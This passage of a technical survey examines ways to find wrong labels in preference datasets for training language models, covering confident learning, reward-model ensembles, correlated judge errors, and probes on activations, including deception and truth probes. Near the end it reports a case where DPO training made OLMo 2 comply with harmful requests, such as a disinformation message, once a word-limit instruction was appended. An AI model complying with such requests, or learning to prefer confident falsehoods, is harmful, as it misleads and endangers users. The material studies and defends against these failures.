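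RW-DPO, a method from Luo and colleagues, can reverse individual labels. It leaves a label at full weight if the policy's ranking of the two responses matches the label or contradicts it only mildly. The weight falls as the contradiction gets stronger, and when it reaches zero, training treats the other response as the winner. When the researchers flipped 10% to 30% of the labels in a language-model experiment, the win rate did not fall as the flips increased. It was also higher than the win rate of ordinary DPO without any added flips, so repairing the added errors cannot explain the whole gain. The method may also fix errors already in the data, or it may help to concentrate training on labels that are easy to predict.

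### What the flag rates of public datasets measure

Confident learning has produced some alarming figures for preference data. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab on five public datasets:

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Items | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
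| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic-HH) | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues present these as estimated noise ratios and conclude that the noise in some datasets is close to 50%. In their implementation appendix, they name Cleanlab but not the classifier that supplied the probabilities, although the result depends on that classifier.

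A classifier that cannot predict the labels flags about half the items, even if every label is correct. Its probabilities are all close to 0.5, so the average for each class, which serves as the threshold, is also about 0.5. Roughly half the items then fall on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. Northcutt and colleagues note that confident learning leaves out items with near-uniform probabilities, but this only works when the classifier is confident enough about other items to keep the thresholds high.

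There is good reason to suspect such a classifier here. Pan and colleagues work with reward models that judge one response at a time. The three datasets with low flag rates suit this approach because they contain scores for single responses, such as a helpfulness score from 0 to 4, which the researchers split at the median into two classes. HH-RLHF and SHP record only which of two responses people preferred. The 321,600 items for HH-RLHF are twice the number of comparisons in its training set, which suggests that each response became a separate item, labelled "chosen" or "rejected". But a mediocre response is chosen over a bad one and rejected in favour of a good one, so a classifier that is not given the other response cannot predict the label, however careful the rater was.

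Another result is evidence against reading 38.97% as an error rate. If that share of labels were wrong at random, a model that always chose the correct answer would match only 61% of the labels. The model Yeh and colleagues trained on the original Anthropic-HH data matched 72% of the labels in its test set, so random errors and close calls together can account for at most 28% of the labels. Errors that follow a pattern could add to this total, since a model can learn to predict them, but confident learning wouldn't flag those errors.

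Other methods give lower figures for the same data. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on all of HH-RLHF disagreed with 25% of its labels, probably an underestimate because the model was trained on those same labels. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) checked whether texts with similar meanings had the same label, without training a classifier. It flagged 15.11% of the labels in a harmlessness dataset from Anthropic and 4.46% in PKU-SafeRLHF, but people did not fully verify either figure. These labels mark whether a conversation is harmful, which is often easier to predict than which of two responses a rater preferred.

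The exact figure matters in practice because SelectiveRM, the training method that Pan and colleagues propose, ignores a share of the data equal to the estimated noise ratio. On SHP, it would discard nearly half the dataset, possibly because the classifier is weak. Pan and colleagues test the method only on the three datasets with low flag rates, so their results don't show the effect of discarding that much data.

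### When most raters make the same mistake

Systematic errors cause the opposite problem, because a classifier can predict them. Suppose that 1,000 comparisons each pair a confident false answer with a hesitant correct one, and that raters prefer the false answer 73% of the time, producing 730 wrong labels and 270 right ones. A well-fitted classifier learns that raters choose the false answer with probability 0.73. Cross-validation does not help, since the held-out labels contain the same mistake. With a threshold of 0.65, as in the example above, confident learning accepts all 730 wrong labels and flags the 270 right ones. Its precision on these comparisons is zero, and flipping the flagged labels would make all 1,000 labels wrong. An adjudicator who reviewed the flagged labels could prevent this by confirming them, but would never see the 730 wrong ones.

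A higher threshold avoids the false alarms but still misses the errors in these 1,000 comparisons. If they belong to a dataset of 10,000, and the other 9,000 are clear-cut with random slips in 4% of their labels, the threshold rises to about 0.89. Confident learning catches the 360 slips but leaves all 1,000 troublesome comparisons out of its count, because 0.73 is below the threshold. It estimates that 4% of the labels are wrong, when the true figure is 10.9%.

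The audit *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that confident learning underestimated label error in a dataset of scanned documents sorted by type. A review of all 40,000 test pages found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of them. Confident learning, run with eleven models, estimated error rates between 2.0% and 6.0%, and with its default settings it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. One likely reason is that the models had learned recurring mistakes from their training labels. This problem may be worse in preference data, because raters can share a liking for confident or flattering answers.

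Methods that correct the loss can amplify a majority's mistake. Robust DPO with ε set to 20% treats part of the dissenting minority as random flips. On the 1,000 comparisons, it would fit a probability of (0.73 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 88%, in favour of the falsehood, where ordinary DPO would fit 73%. RE-PO, with a reliability of 0.9 and a policy that has learned the raters' preference, assigns 96% confidence to the wrong labels and 77% to the right ones. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead their method to treat wrong labels as reliable, but here even a sound starting model could learn the mistake from the data.

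Better statistics cannremove this problem, because the labels do not show whether the majority or the minority is right. Luo and colleagues point out that their training objective stays the same if every label is reversed and every reliability weight w is replaced by 1 − w. They choose between these two solutions by starting from a policy trained on the labels as given, which means trusting the majority. Comparing several reward models doesn't solve the problem either if they all learned from raters with the same habit.

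The auditor therefore needs information from outside the dataset. *CleanRM* uses a small set of labels that experts have checked. It estimates error rates for each response and adjusts them until the corrected labels resemble the expert labels on similar texts. Then it trains a reward model with a loss like robust DPO's, but with a separate correction for each item. The expert labels can reveal a shared mistake only if they include the kind of response on which raters make it, so someone has to suspect the mistake in advance or check a broad sample. Another possible source of outside information is a probe trained to separate true from false statements without using the raters' labels.

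## Flagging labels that reward models dispute

Confident learning compares each label with one model's predictions. An auditor with several reward models can also check whether the models agree with one another. If they disagree, it is uncertain which response is better, but if they all dispute the rater's label, the label is suspect. The auditor has to distinguish these cases, because uncertainty about which response is better is no reason to flip a label.

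### Uncertain comparisons and suspect labels

Suppose the auditor has M reward models. Model m gives a comparison the reward gap

d_m = r_m(chosen) − r_m(rejected)

which is negative when the model contradicts the label. The mean gap μ and the spread s, which is the standard deviation across models, are

μ = (d₁ + … + d_M) / M

s = √( [(d₁ − μ)² + … + (d_M − μ)²] / M )

Three invented comparisons, each scored by five models, show how the two numbers work together:

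| Reward gaps | Mean | Spread | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6, −1.2, 0.9, −1.4, 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.16 | The models disagree, so the comparison is uncertain |
| −2.1, −1.8, −2.4, −1.9, −2.3 | −2.1 | 0.23 | The models all contradict the label, so it is suspect |
| 0.1, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2, 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.14 | The models agree that the responses are about equally good |

The last case can hide a real division among raters. Fang and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry model can represent split opinions only by shrinking the gap between the two rewards, so it can't distinguish a pair that everyone finds similar from one where half the raters strongly prefer each response. They give their reward model a second output for the variance of the reward, but comparisons alone can't determine it, because doubling every reward and every standard deviation leaves the predictions unchanged. They therefore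 also need labels that rate single responses against two quality thresholds.

A small gap is mainly a reason to doubt the model. *CAMEL* (2026), which proposes giving low-confidence comparisons a further round of reasoning, tested six models and found that their mistakes were concentrated at small gaps. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (2025), Lin, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 comparisons from Anthropic-HH 12 times each. Among the fifth of comparisons with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times in more than half the cases and matched the original labels 83% of the time. Among the fifth with the smallest gaps, it matched them less than half the time.

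Lin and colleagues select training data by the size of the gap and ignore its sign. Their filter therefore treats a gap of −6 the same as a gap of 6, and it keeps clear comparisons whether their labels are right or wrong. An auditor also needs the sign to find errors.

### Ten models trained on the same labels

The method of averaging gaps to find wrong labels goes back to Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, in a different order each time, and called a comparison's mean gap its "preference strength". It was negative for about 25% of the training comparisons in Anthropic-HH, which means the models on average disagreed with labels they had been trained on. The published version, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024),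 reports about 15% for a dataset of summaries.

In one Anthropic-HH comparison, a user asks how to study for a test. The response labelled as better is "That's a tough one", and the other is a paragraph of sensible advice. The mean gap is −5.86, with a spread of 0.75. In another, both responses ask a user who wants to take up running what kind of programme they want, and the mean gap is 0.0027, with a spread of 0.22. In a third, a user asks for a singer's home address. The response labelled as better is a refusal, and the other supplies an address. The mean gap is 9.16, with a spread of 0.99.

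The spread is largest where the answer is clearest, and Wang and colleagues found the same pattern across the dataset, so raw spread is a poor measure of uncertainty. The mean gap for the study advice is almost eight standard deviations below zero, so the size of the gap varies between models, but they all score the rejected response higher. It is better to compare the spread with the mean, or to count how many models score the rejected response higher.

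To check the method, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a held-out set, sorted the set by mean gap and divided it into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the lowest group, 54.4% of the group nearest zero and 95.6% of the highest group. If GPT-4 is right, about 84% of the labels in the lowest group are wrong, but that group is only about 3% of the held-out set, and near zero the share of wrong labels falls to about 46%. An auditor who flipped every label with a negative gap would therefore flip many that are about as likely to be right as wrong.

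In another test, the researchers divided the training data into tenths by mean gap and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on held-out labels. Flipping the labels in those tenths made them about as useful as ordinary data. This is weaker evidence of error than it seems, because the lowest tenths contain, by construction, the labels that go most against the pattern in the rest of the dataset. A model trained only on those labels should learn the opposite pattern, even if they record a minority's sincere tastes.

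Wang and colleagues then tried three ways of using the mean gap:

- Flipping reverses the 10% of labels with the lowest mean gaps.
- Soft labels replace each label with the probability σ(μ). At a mean gap of −2.1, training gives the labelled winner a weight of 11% and the other response 89%.
- An adaptive margin keeps the label but demands a larger score difference where μ is large. The loss becomes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − μ), if one reads the printed formula, which leaves μ outside σ, as a slip. A negative μ lowers the loss, so the margin weakens a suspect label without reversing it.

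The loss with soft labels is lowest when the new model's gap equals μ. The new model therefore learns to copy the average of the ten old models, and the raters' labels affect it only through those models.

The researchers trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4-turbo compare its responses with those of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. Each column of the table gives the wins and losses on 100 prompts, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

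| Treatment | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries of Reddit posts | Summaries of news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 53–35 |
| Margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 49–36 |
| Flipping, then margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 | 52–34 |
| Soft labels | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 61–34 |

Flipping labels helped greatly with harmlessness but not with helpfulness. The eight-model committee of Yeh and colleagues also disputed harmlessness labels the most, often because both responses were bad, so some of the gain may come from replacing the crowdworkers' standard with one closer to GPT-4's. On Reddit posts, the margin alone worked better than flipping, which suggests that emphasising clear comparisons mattered more there than correcting labels. Reinforcement learning was also steadier with the treated reward models, although the researchers had removed the KL penalty that normally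 limits optimization pressure.

### When to keep a label and when to flip it

Flipping a fixed 10% of labels makes sense only if about 10% are wrong. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong et al., 2024) uses two thresholds instead. It trains simulated robots from preferences between short clips of movement, and rechecks the labels as the reward model learns. The thresholds apply to the loss on each label, −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner. At a gap of −2.1, the loss is 2.2.

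The lower threshold decides which labels to keep. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ), so the loss on a reversed label would be at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), or roughly −ln ρ + ρ/2. A label with a smaller loss can't be a reversed one. In practice, Cheng and colleagues set ρ to the largest loss among the labels kept at the previous update, and they add some tolerance:

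lower threshold = −ln ρ + ρ/2 + β · (standard deviation of the losses)

β starts at 3 and falls to 1 during training because early losses fluctuate more. If ρ stays at 0.2 and the standard deviation at 0.3, the threshold falls from 2.6 to 2.0. A label with a loss of 2.2 would then count as trustworthy at the start of training but not at the end.

The upper threshold, above which labels are flipped, is fixed at 3 ln 10, or about 6.9. A label reaches it only when the model assigns it a probability below about 0.001. Even the label against the study advice, with a gap of −5.86, would not be flipped. Training leaves out labels between the two thresholds.

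With 30% of labels flipped at random, a robot arm learned to press a button in 26% of trials with neither threshold, 35% with only the upper one, 51% with only the lower one and 80% with both. These are averages over five runs, which varied widely. The researchers also asked five students with no background in robotics to judge clips of a simulated one-legged robot. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function written by experts, but the robot still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 labels.

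These tasks have a clear goal, which makes errors easier to recognise than in conversation. The argument for the lower threshold assumes that the model is confident about every correct label. If the data include just one evenly balanced comparison, ρ is at least ln 2, or 0.69. The bound on the loss of a reversed label is then at most 0.69, so it no longer separates right labels from wrong ones. Preference data for language models contain many evenly balanced comparisons.

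The size of the gaps also depends on how noisy the data are. When Wu randomly swapped labels in Anthropic-HH, the average gap halved at 16% swapped for a small reward model and at 33% for a larger one. A fixed threshold for flipping labels would therefore catch fewer errors as errors became more common.

### In-house ensembles and outside committees

Averaging ten models trained on the audited dataset can cancel out random variation from training, but not errors that raters made consistently enough for a model to learn. Wang's ten models also differ only in the order of their training data, so there is little to make them disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an earlier finding that ensembles are more useful when their members already differ before reward-model training. Label noise can also bias models toward longer responses. In Wu's experiment,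 the correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. An ensemble trained on noisy data may therefore flag labels partly because the rater preferred the shorter response.

Outside models, such as the committee that Yeh and colleagues used, avoid learning errors from the audited dataset if they have not trained on it, but they may have learned the same errors elsewhere. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had highly similar training data.

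If n judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of c, their average vote is about as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) · c)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to language models prompted to pick the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

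Suppose ten judges, each right 63% of the time, all oppose a label that had a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the label would now have a 96% chance of being wrong. If their errors are correlated, so that together they provide only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, the chance is about 42%, and the unanimous committee is still more likely to be wrong than the rater. The 42% is only a rough guide, because the formula behind the 3.5 describes the variance of an average, not the reliability of a unanimous vote.

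Better models still make correlated errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had found that more accurate models share more of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families, tested on a language-understanding task, provided as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and that no reweighting could raise that to three.

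It is less clear whether choosing models from different developers helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, found an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. On RewardBench, however, Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from one company. Mixing strong and weak models added independent evidence, but the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

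Wrong reference labels can distort all these measurements, which matters especially for an audit. The measurements count a judge as wrong when it contradicts the reference label, so if the label is wrong, every good judge appears to err at once. Suppose 3% of reference labels are wrong and each judge makes independent mistakes on 5% of comparisons. The judges' measured accuracy would be about 92%, and their errors would appear correlated at 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the reference labels barely changed the result for their ten open-model judges, but those judges were right only about 63% of the time. The effect is much larger for accurate judges, so some of the strongest models' shared errors may be errors in the benchmark.

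Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that noise in the reference looks exactly like an error that all judges share, and that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every reward model adds a point for a confident tone, for example, the scores are the same as if confident responses really were one point better. Disagreement between models reveals only the errors they don't share, so low disagreement is no evidence that the committee is right.

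An outside committee also reflects the standard in its own training data. If the guidelines ask raters to prefer the shorter of two accurate answers and the committee was trained on the preferences of people who liked detail, its models will all disagree with labels that follow the instructions. An in-house ensemble would probably learn the rule from the data, but it may also repeat the raters' mistakes. The auditor can estimate how often the outside committee flags labels that correctly follow the guidelines by having people re-judge a sample of the flagged comparisons under those guidelines.

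### Choosing which comparisons people should judge

Reward models can also be used to choose what people label. Cheng and colleagues request new labels on clips where their reward models disagree, then drop or flip labels that conflict with the trained model's predictions. But they use the same selection rule for every method they compare, so their results do not show whether the rule helps. For language models, Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random, and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error.

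Methods that look for contradicted labels have done better. In *RLTHF*, a language model labels all the comparisons and a reward model learns from those labels. The method sorts the comparisons by reward gap and finds the point where the gaps stop being strongly positive. If that point is a gap of 2, it automatically flips every label with a gap below −2. People then review the labels from −2 upwards, and a new reward model learns from the corrected labels. After several rounds, the labels were about as accurate as those from full human annotation, with 6% to 7% of the human work.

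"Accurate" here means matching the existing human labels in Anthropic-HH and a summarisation dataset. The experiment shows that a few human judgements can make an AI rater agree with human raters, but not that the method would find the human raters' own errors.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* starts from comparisons that people have carefully verified, using search engines for factual claims and running code where necessary. It tests a reward model on each one and retrieves similar comparisons from a large unverified pool. It retrieves eight if the model gives the verified label a probability p of one half or less, and otherwise 8 · (1 − p), rounded up, which is four at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9. Several language models then relabel the retrieved comparisons, with human-verified examples as a guide. Eight rounds produced about a million comparisons.

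The two schemes can find different errors. *RLTHF* directs people to labels that its reward model contradicts, and it checks fewer than 0.1% of the comparisons in the region where the model and the labels agree most. Those checks are enough to reveal a gross misunderstanding of the task, but they could easily miss a mistake confined to one kind of comparison. *Skywork-Reward-V2* can find a mistake that the model has learned from its training labels, because the verified labels contradict the model, but only if someone has verified a comparison of the relevant kind.

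### In what sense these scores are internals

Wang's reward models have a linear output layer, so they are in effect probes on a language model's last layer. An auditor who flags labels by reward gap is therefore already using a model's internals.

But that layer is trained to predict the raters' choices. Even if the activations distinguish true statements from false ones, training gives this information weight in the score only to the extent that it helps predict the labels. If raters prefer confident falsehoods on some topic, being true may lower a response's score. A probe on the same activations can instead be trained to distinguish statements known to be true from those known to be false.

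## Flagging labels with probes on a model's activations

What a probe can reveal about a label depends on the examples used to train the probe. These may be raters' choices, verified facts, or responses that show a change in a model's behaviour.

### From two responses to a flag

The auditor runs a frozen model over the prompt with the chosen response, and then over the same prompt with the rejected one. Each run yields a vector of activations h from one layer, taken either at the last token or as an average over the response. A linear probe with weights w then gives the comparison the gap

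w · h(chosen) − w · h(rejected)

and the auditor flags the label if the gap is negative, or below some stricter threshold. Suppose the vectors had only two entries, (0.4, 1.2) for the chosen response and (0.9, 0.3) for the rejected one, and the weights were (2, −1). The scores would be −0.4 and 1.5, the gap −1.9, and the probe would give the label a 13% chance of being right. Real vectors have thousands of entries.

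Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, found that probes worked best on layers from the middle of the network onwards, and that averaging activations over the response's tokens worked about as well as using only the last token's. But when they averaged over the prompt as well as the response, they could no longer tell chosen and rejected responses apart.

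The auditor can train the probe on single responses or on differences between two, with similar results. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, points out that a linear score of the difference between two responses equals the difference between their linear scores. A nonlinear network could in principle learn more from seeing both responses, but one given both together picked the preferred response in 65.6% of comparisons, against 64.9% for one that scored them separately.

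### Probes that predict raters' choices

Galatolo and Beloucif wanted to save on annotation. They trained a probe on 500 labelled comparisons and used it to label up to 50,000 others. Its accuracy on held-out labels also shows how many labels an auditor would have to flag:

| Dataset | Labels the probe matched | Labels it would dispute |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic-HH) | 58–62% | 38–42% |
| UltraFeedback | 60–63% | 37–40% |
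| Nectar | 75–80% | 20–25% |

The small training set only partly explains the low figure for HH-RLHF. Kirin used 32,000 training comparisons and a different model, and its linear probe still matched only 61.5% of the labels.

Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that their probe is close to the limit on HH-RLHF, because raters agree with one another only about 63% of the time. But the limit can be higher than this rate. If every comparison were equally contested, each rater would choose the more popular response 75.5% of the time (0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63), and a probe that always picked that response would match 75.5% of the labels. The limit is as low as 63% only if raters are unanimous on about a quarter of the comparisons and choose at random on the rest. The reward model that Yeh and colleagues trained on this dataset matched 72% of its test labels, so many of the probe's disagreements with the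 labels are probably the probe's own mistakes.

Suppose 10% of the labels in a dataset of 10,000 are wrong, and the probe is equally reliable on right and wrong ones. A probe that matches 61% of the labels would flag the other 3,900, of which about 640 would be wrong. That is a precision of 16%, only six points above the 10% an auditor would get by flagging at random. A probe that matches 78%, as on Nectar, would flag 2,200 labels with a precision of 39%.

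Galatolo and Beloucif found that a stricter threshold, which would have the auditor check only the labels that the probe contradicts most confidently, improved precision very little. They also read the cases where their probe most confidently contradicted HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback labels and found no consistent pattern. On these datasets, the probe's disagreements were concentrated on pairs of responses of similar length, where the choice is often subjective.

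Training on the probe's labels confirms that they are worse than the raters'. With DPO on HH-RLHF, training on 500 human labels extended by the probe to 50,000 worked about as well as training on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. When people compared responses from two 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, the one trained on the probe's labels won 21% of the time and lost 65% of the time to the one trained on all the original labels. These experiments used the probe to replace every label, which is much more drastic than using it for an audit.

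IPO, a variant of DPO, gave the opposite result, with the model trained on probe labels winning 76% of the human comparisons. On Nectar, IPO models trained on probe labels usually beat those trained on the original labels, but they won or tied only 14% to 50% of the time against models trained on random labels. Since IPO did better with random labels, we can't use its results to judge which labels are more accurate.

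The choice of model also affects whose preferences the probe can represent. Galatolo and Beloucif studied PRISM, whose raters come from many countries. They found that a pretrained model's activations separated chosen from rejected responses, but that the separation shrank or disappeared after training on standard preferences. An auditor who probes a finished chatbot may therefore be more likely to flag a minority's consistent tastes as noise.

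These probes also learn any mistake that most raters share, as confident learning does. Galatolo and Beloucif saw diminishing returns beyond 500 training labels, so a developer could address this by paying experts to verify that many, training a probe on them, and looking for labels in the full dataset that contradict the probe's predictions.

### Probes on an AI rater

If the rater is a language model, the auditor can examine its activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, gave 50 open models a prompt with two answers and trained probes on the activations just before each model stated its verdict. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because models often favour the first or the second answer regardless of content.

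The adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark is built so that the answer that looks better is the worse one. On it, the models' verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, while probes on the same models' activations matched them 84.6% of the time. The activations contained the information needed for a better verdict, but it did not determine the models' output. Probes may therefore be able to detect an AI rater's systematic errors from its activations, if there are human labels to train them on.

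How much probes help depends heavily on the data. Across eight benchmarks, probes beat the plain verdict by 12 percentage points on average, but the lead fell to about 7 points when the verdict was also averaged over both orders. On HH-RLHF, the averaged verdict was right 58.2% of the time and the probes about 56%, so the probes had no advantage there. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the gain was largest where response length alone predicted the human label. They suggest training a length-only classifier first, and reading activations only if that classifier is right at least 75% of the time.

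They then tested whether the probe's labels make better training data than the AI rater's verdicts. They used DPO to train small policies on the same comparisons, labelled with the rater's verdicts, a probe's labels or human labels, and measured how often each policy ranked held-out comparisons as people had. Probe labels did better than verdicts in four of five settings and about equally well in the fifth. In one LLMBar setting, accuracy was 46.3% with verdicts, 78.7% with probe labels and 82.5% with human labels. On a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, the gains were only one to three points.

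The LLMBar gain is less impressive than it looks. Always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on that benchmark, and the recipe for the probe labels did not control for length. A policy that learned from the probe only to prefer short answers could have scored about as well. The result also comes from only 80 test comparisons.

A more modest use of the same probe is to decide which comparisons a person should judge. On LLMBar, the probe's confidence predicted its own errors much better than the strength of the model's verdict predicted the verdict's errors, but on HH-RLHF it did slightly worse. When Mukherjee and Sitaram required at least 90% precision, the probe could judge every comparison in RewardBench 2 and 88% of those in an easier benchmark, but none in the difficult, subjective datasets, so people would have had to judge all of those. Probes also failed to transfer between datasets.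 One trained on LLMBar did much worse on RewardBench 2 than the model's plain verdict did, so each dataset needs its own human labels.

### Probes trained to recognise truth or deception

To find mistakes that raters share, an auditor needs a probe that was not trained on raters' labels. One approach uses contrast pairs, which are two copies of a text with opposite endings. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" can be followed by "This statement is true" or "This statement is false". *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts this to comparisons. Both copies given to the model contain the same two responses, but one ends with a statement that Choice 1 is better and the other with a statement that Choice 2 is better.

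Let h₁ and h₂ be the activations at the end of the two versions, and μ₁ and μ₂ the averages of h₁ and h₂ over the dataset. The probe works on

(h₁ − μ₁) − (h₂ − μ₂)

Everything the two versions share cancels out, and subtracting the averages removes the constant difference between the words "1" and "2". The remaining difference should mostly reflect which ending fits what the model has learned. Maiya and colleagues then take the direction along which these differences vary most as the probe. This step needs no labels, but the direction has no inherent sign, so someone has to determine which end means "Choice 1 is better".

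For every model tested except one very small one, the unsupervised probes matched human judgements better than the model's prompted answers did. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons judged by a panel of people, unsupervised probes and probes trained on human labels both reached an F1 score (which combines precision with the true positive rate) of about 0.8. Errors in the audited dataset's labels can't affect the unsupervised probes, because they aren't trained on those labels. But all the models had already gone through preference training, so the habits of earlier raters may have shaped the direction that the method finds.

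That direction also represents which response is better overall. To find factual errors that raters share, an auditor would instead train a probe on statements that someone has checked. The earlier example had 1,000 comparisons between a confident false answer and a hesitant correct one, with 730 wrong labels, none of which confident learning could find. Suppose a truth probe scores the correct answer higher in 80% of the comparisons, whether the label is right or wrong. Flagging the labels that disagree with the probe would pick out 584 wrong labels and 54 right ones, so about 92% of the flagged labels would be wrong.

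In most of the other 9,000 comparisons in that dataset, both responses are accurate or accuracy is beside the point, so small differences in the truth score mean nothing. If the probe flagged only 5% of the 9,000 labels, overall precision would fall to a little over half. An auditor should therefore flag a label only when one response scores clearly as false and the other clearly as true. This rule may still miss a single wrong date in a long answer, because averaging over hundreds of tokens dilutes its effect.

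Some evidence suggests that models represent correctness in a readable form. *SparseRM* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In one layer of Gemma 2, it looked for features that separate good from bad answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. One of the ten strongest features had the automatically generated description "WRONG, untrue remarks". The paper counts four of the ten as relevant to correctness, but the descriptions of the other three of those four concern summaries, disagreement and joking, which are only loosely related to it.

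Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, trained separate probes for correctness, verbosity and other qualities on the activations of reward models. Their correctness probes were right about 65% to 75% of the time on a two-way choice. However, several unrelated reward models have exactly the same scores, with two at 74.5% for correctness and many more at 90.9% for complexity. This would be expected if the probes had only learned to give the more common answer every time. The correctness labels also came from human raters, who may have believed false answers that were stated confidently.

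Deception probes instead learn from examples in which a model states something it represents as false, so they should miss sincere mistakes. An auditor could use one to find comparisons in which a rater rewarded a lie, and some researchers propose sending such comparisons to experts. It is best to run the probe on the model that wrote the responses, because the activations of another model reading them may not show whether the first was lying.

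### Probes built from a change in behaviour

An auditor can start from something undesirable that a model learned in training and look for the labels that caused it, without having to define truth or quality. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) did this with OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers have published their preference data and the model's versions before and after DPO. The pre-DPO version had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses.

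DPO unintentionally made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests that included an instruction about length, tone or format. The SFT and DPO models both refused a request to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the SFT model still refused, but the DPO model complied in 95 of 100 attempts. Results were similar for other requests of this kind, and the effect was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

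The researchers generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 on which only the DPO model complied, and only with the extra instruction. They ran the SFT model over both models' responses to each of these, averaged the activations over each response, and computed

b = average of [ h(DPO response) − h(SFT response) ]

This vector points from refusal towards the new behaviour. For each comparison in the DPO data they computed a second vector from the same model and measured how closely the two align:

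d = h(chosen) − h(rejected)

similarity = (b · d) / (|b| |d|)

This cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when a label pushes the model in the direction of b. To check b, Xiao and Aranguri added it to the SFT model's activations. The model then complied with harmful requests more often, but only when the requests included an extra instruction.

They used the similarity to rank all 378,000 comparisons. In the top five, the chosen response complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one declined. They then removed comparisons from the top of the ranking or swapped their labels, repeated the DPO training from the SFT model, and measured harmful compliance on 120 real user requests:

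| Change to the data | Fall in harmful compliance | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 comparisons | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels of the same 30,000 | 78% | Slightly more such refusals, and a small drop in mathematics |
| Remove all comparisons involving four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% | No significant drop in mathematics |

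The main text describes removal as harmless on a test of excessive refusal, but the appendix reports that both removal and swapping slightly increased such refusals. The four models in the last row were identified by a variant of the method that uses each comparison's highest similarity to any of the 150 individual difference vectors. Removing every comparison that involves them is also much less selective. It would discard over a third of the dataset if the 20 models appeared equally often, whereas removing 30,000 comparisons discards 8%.

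Xiao and Aranguri compared their probe's ranking with two others. One used gradients to estimate how far training on each comparison would push the model towards the harmful responses. The other ranked comparisons by the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings of the two responses. The probe reduced harmful compliance the most when 30,000 comparisons were removed, but both alternatives did better at 3,000, the smallest number tested. The result at 3,000 matters for an audit in which an expensive adjudicator can check only the top of the list.

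Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with GPT-5-mini. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 requests, the researchers had both models respond to each of the 8,000 requests 100 times with the extra instruction and 100 times without it, and GPT-5-mini rated all 3.2 million responses. The gradient method used the same 150 requests, but the toxicity ranking doesn't need them, so it may be the cheapest option for a developer who wants to investigate a single behaviour.

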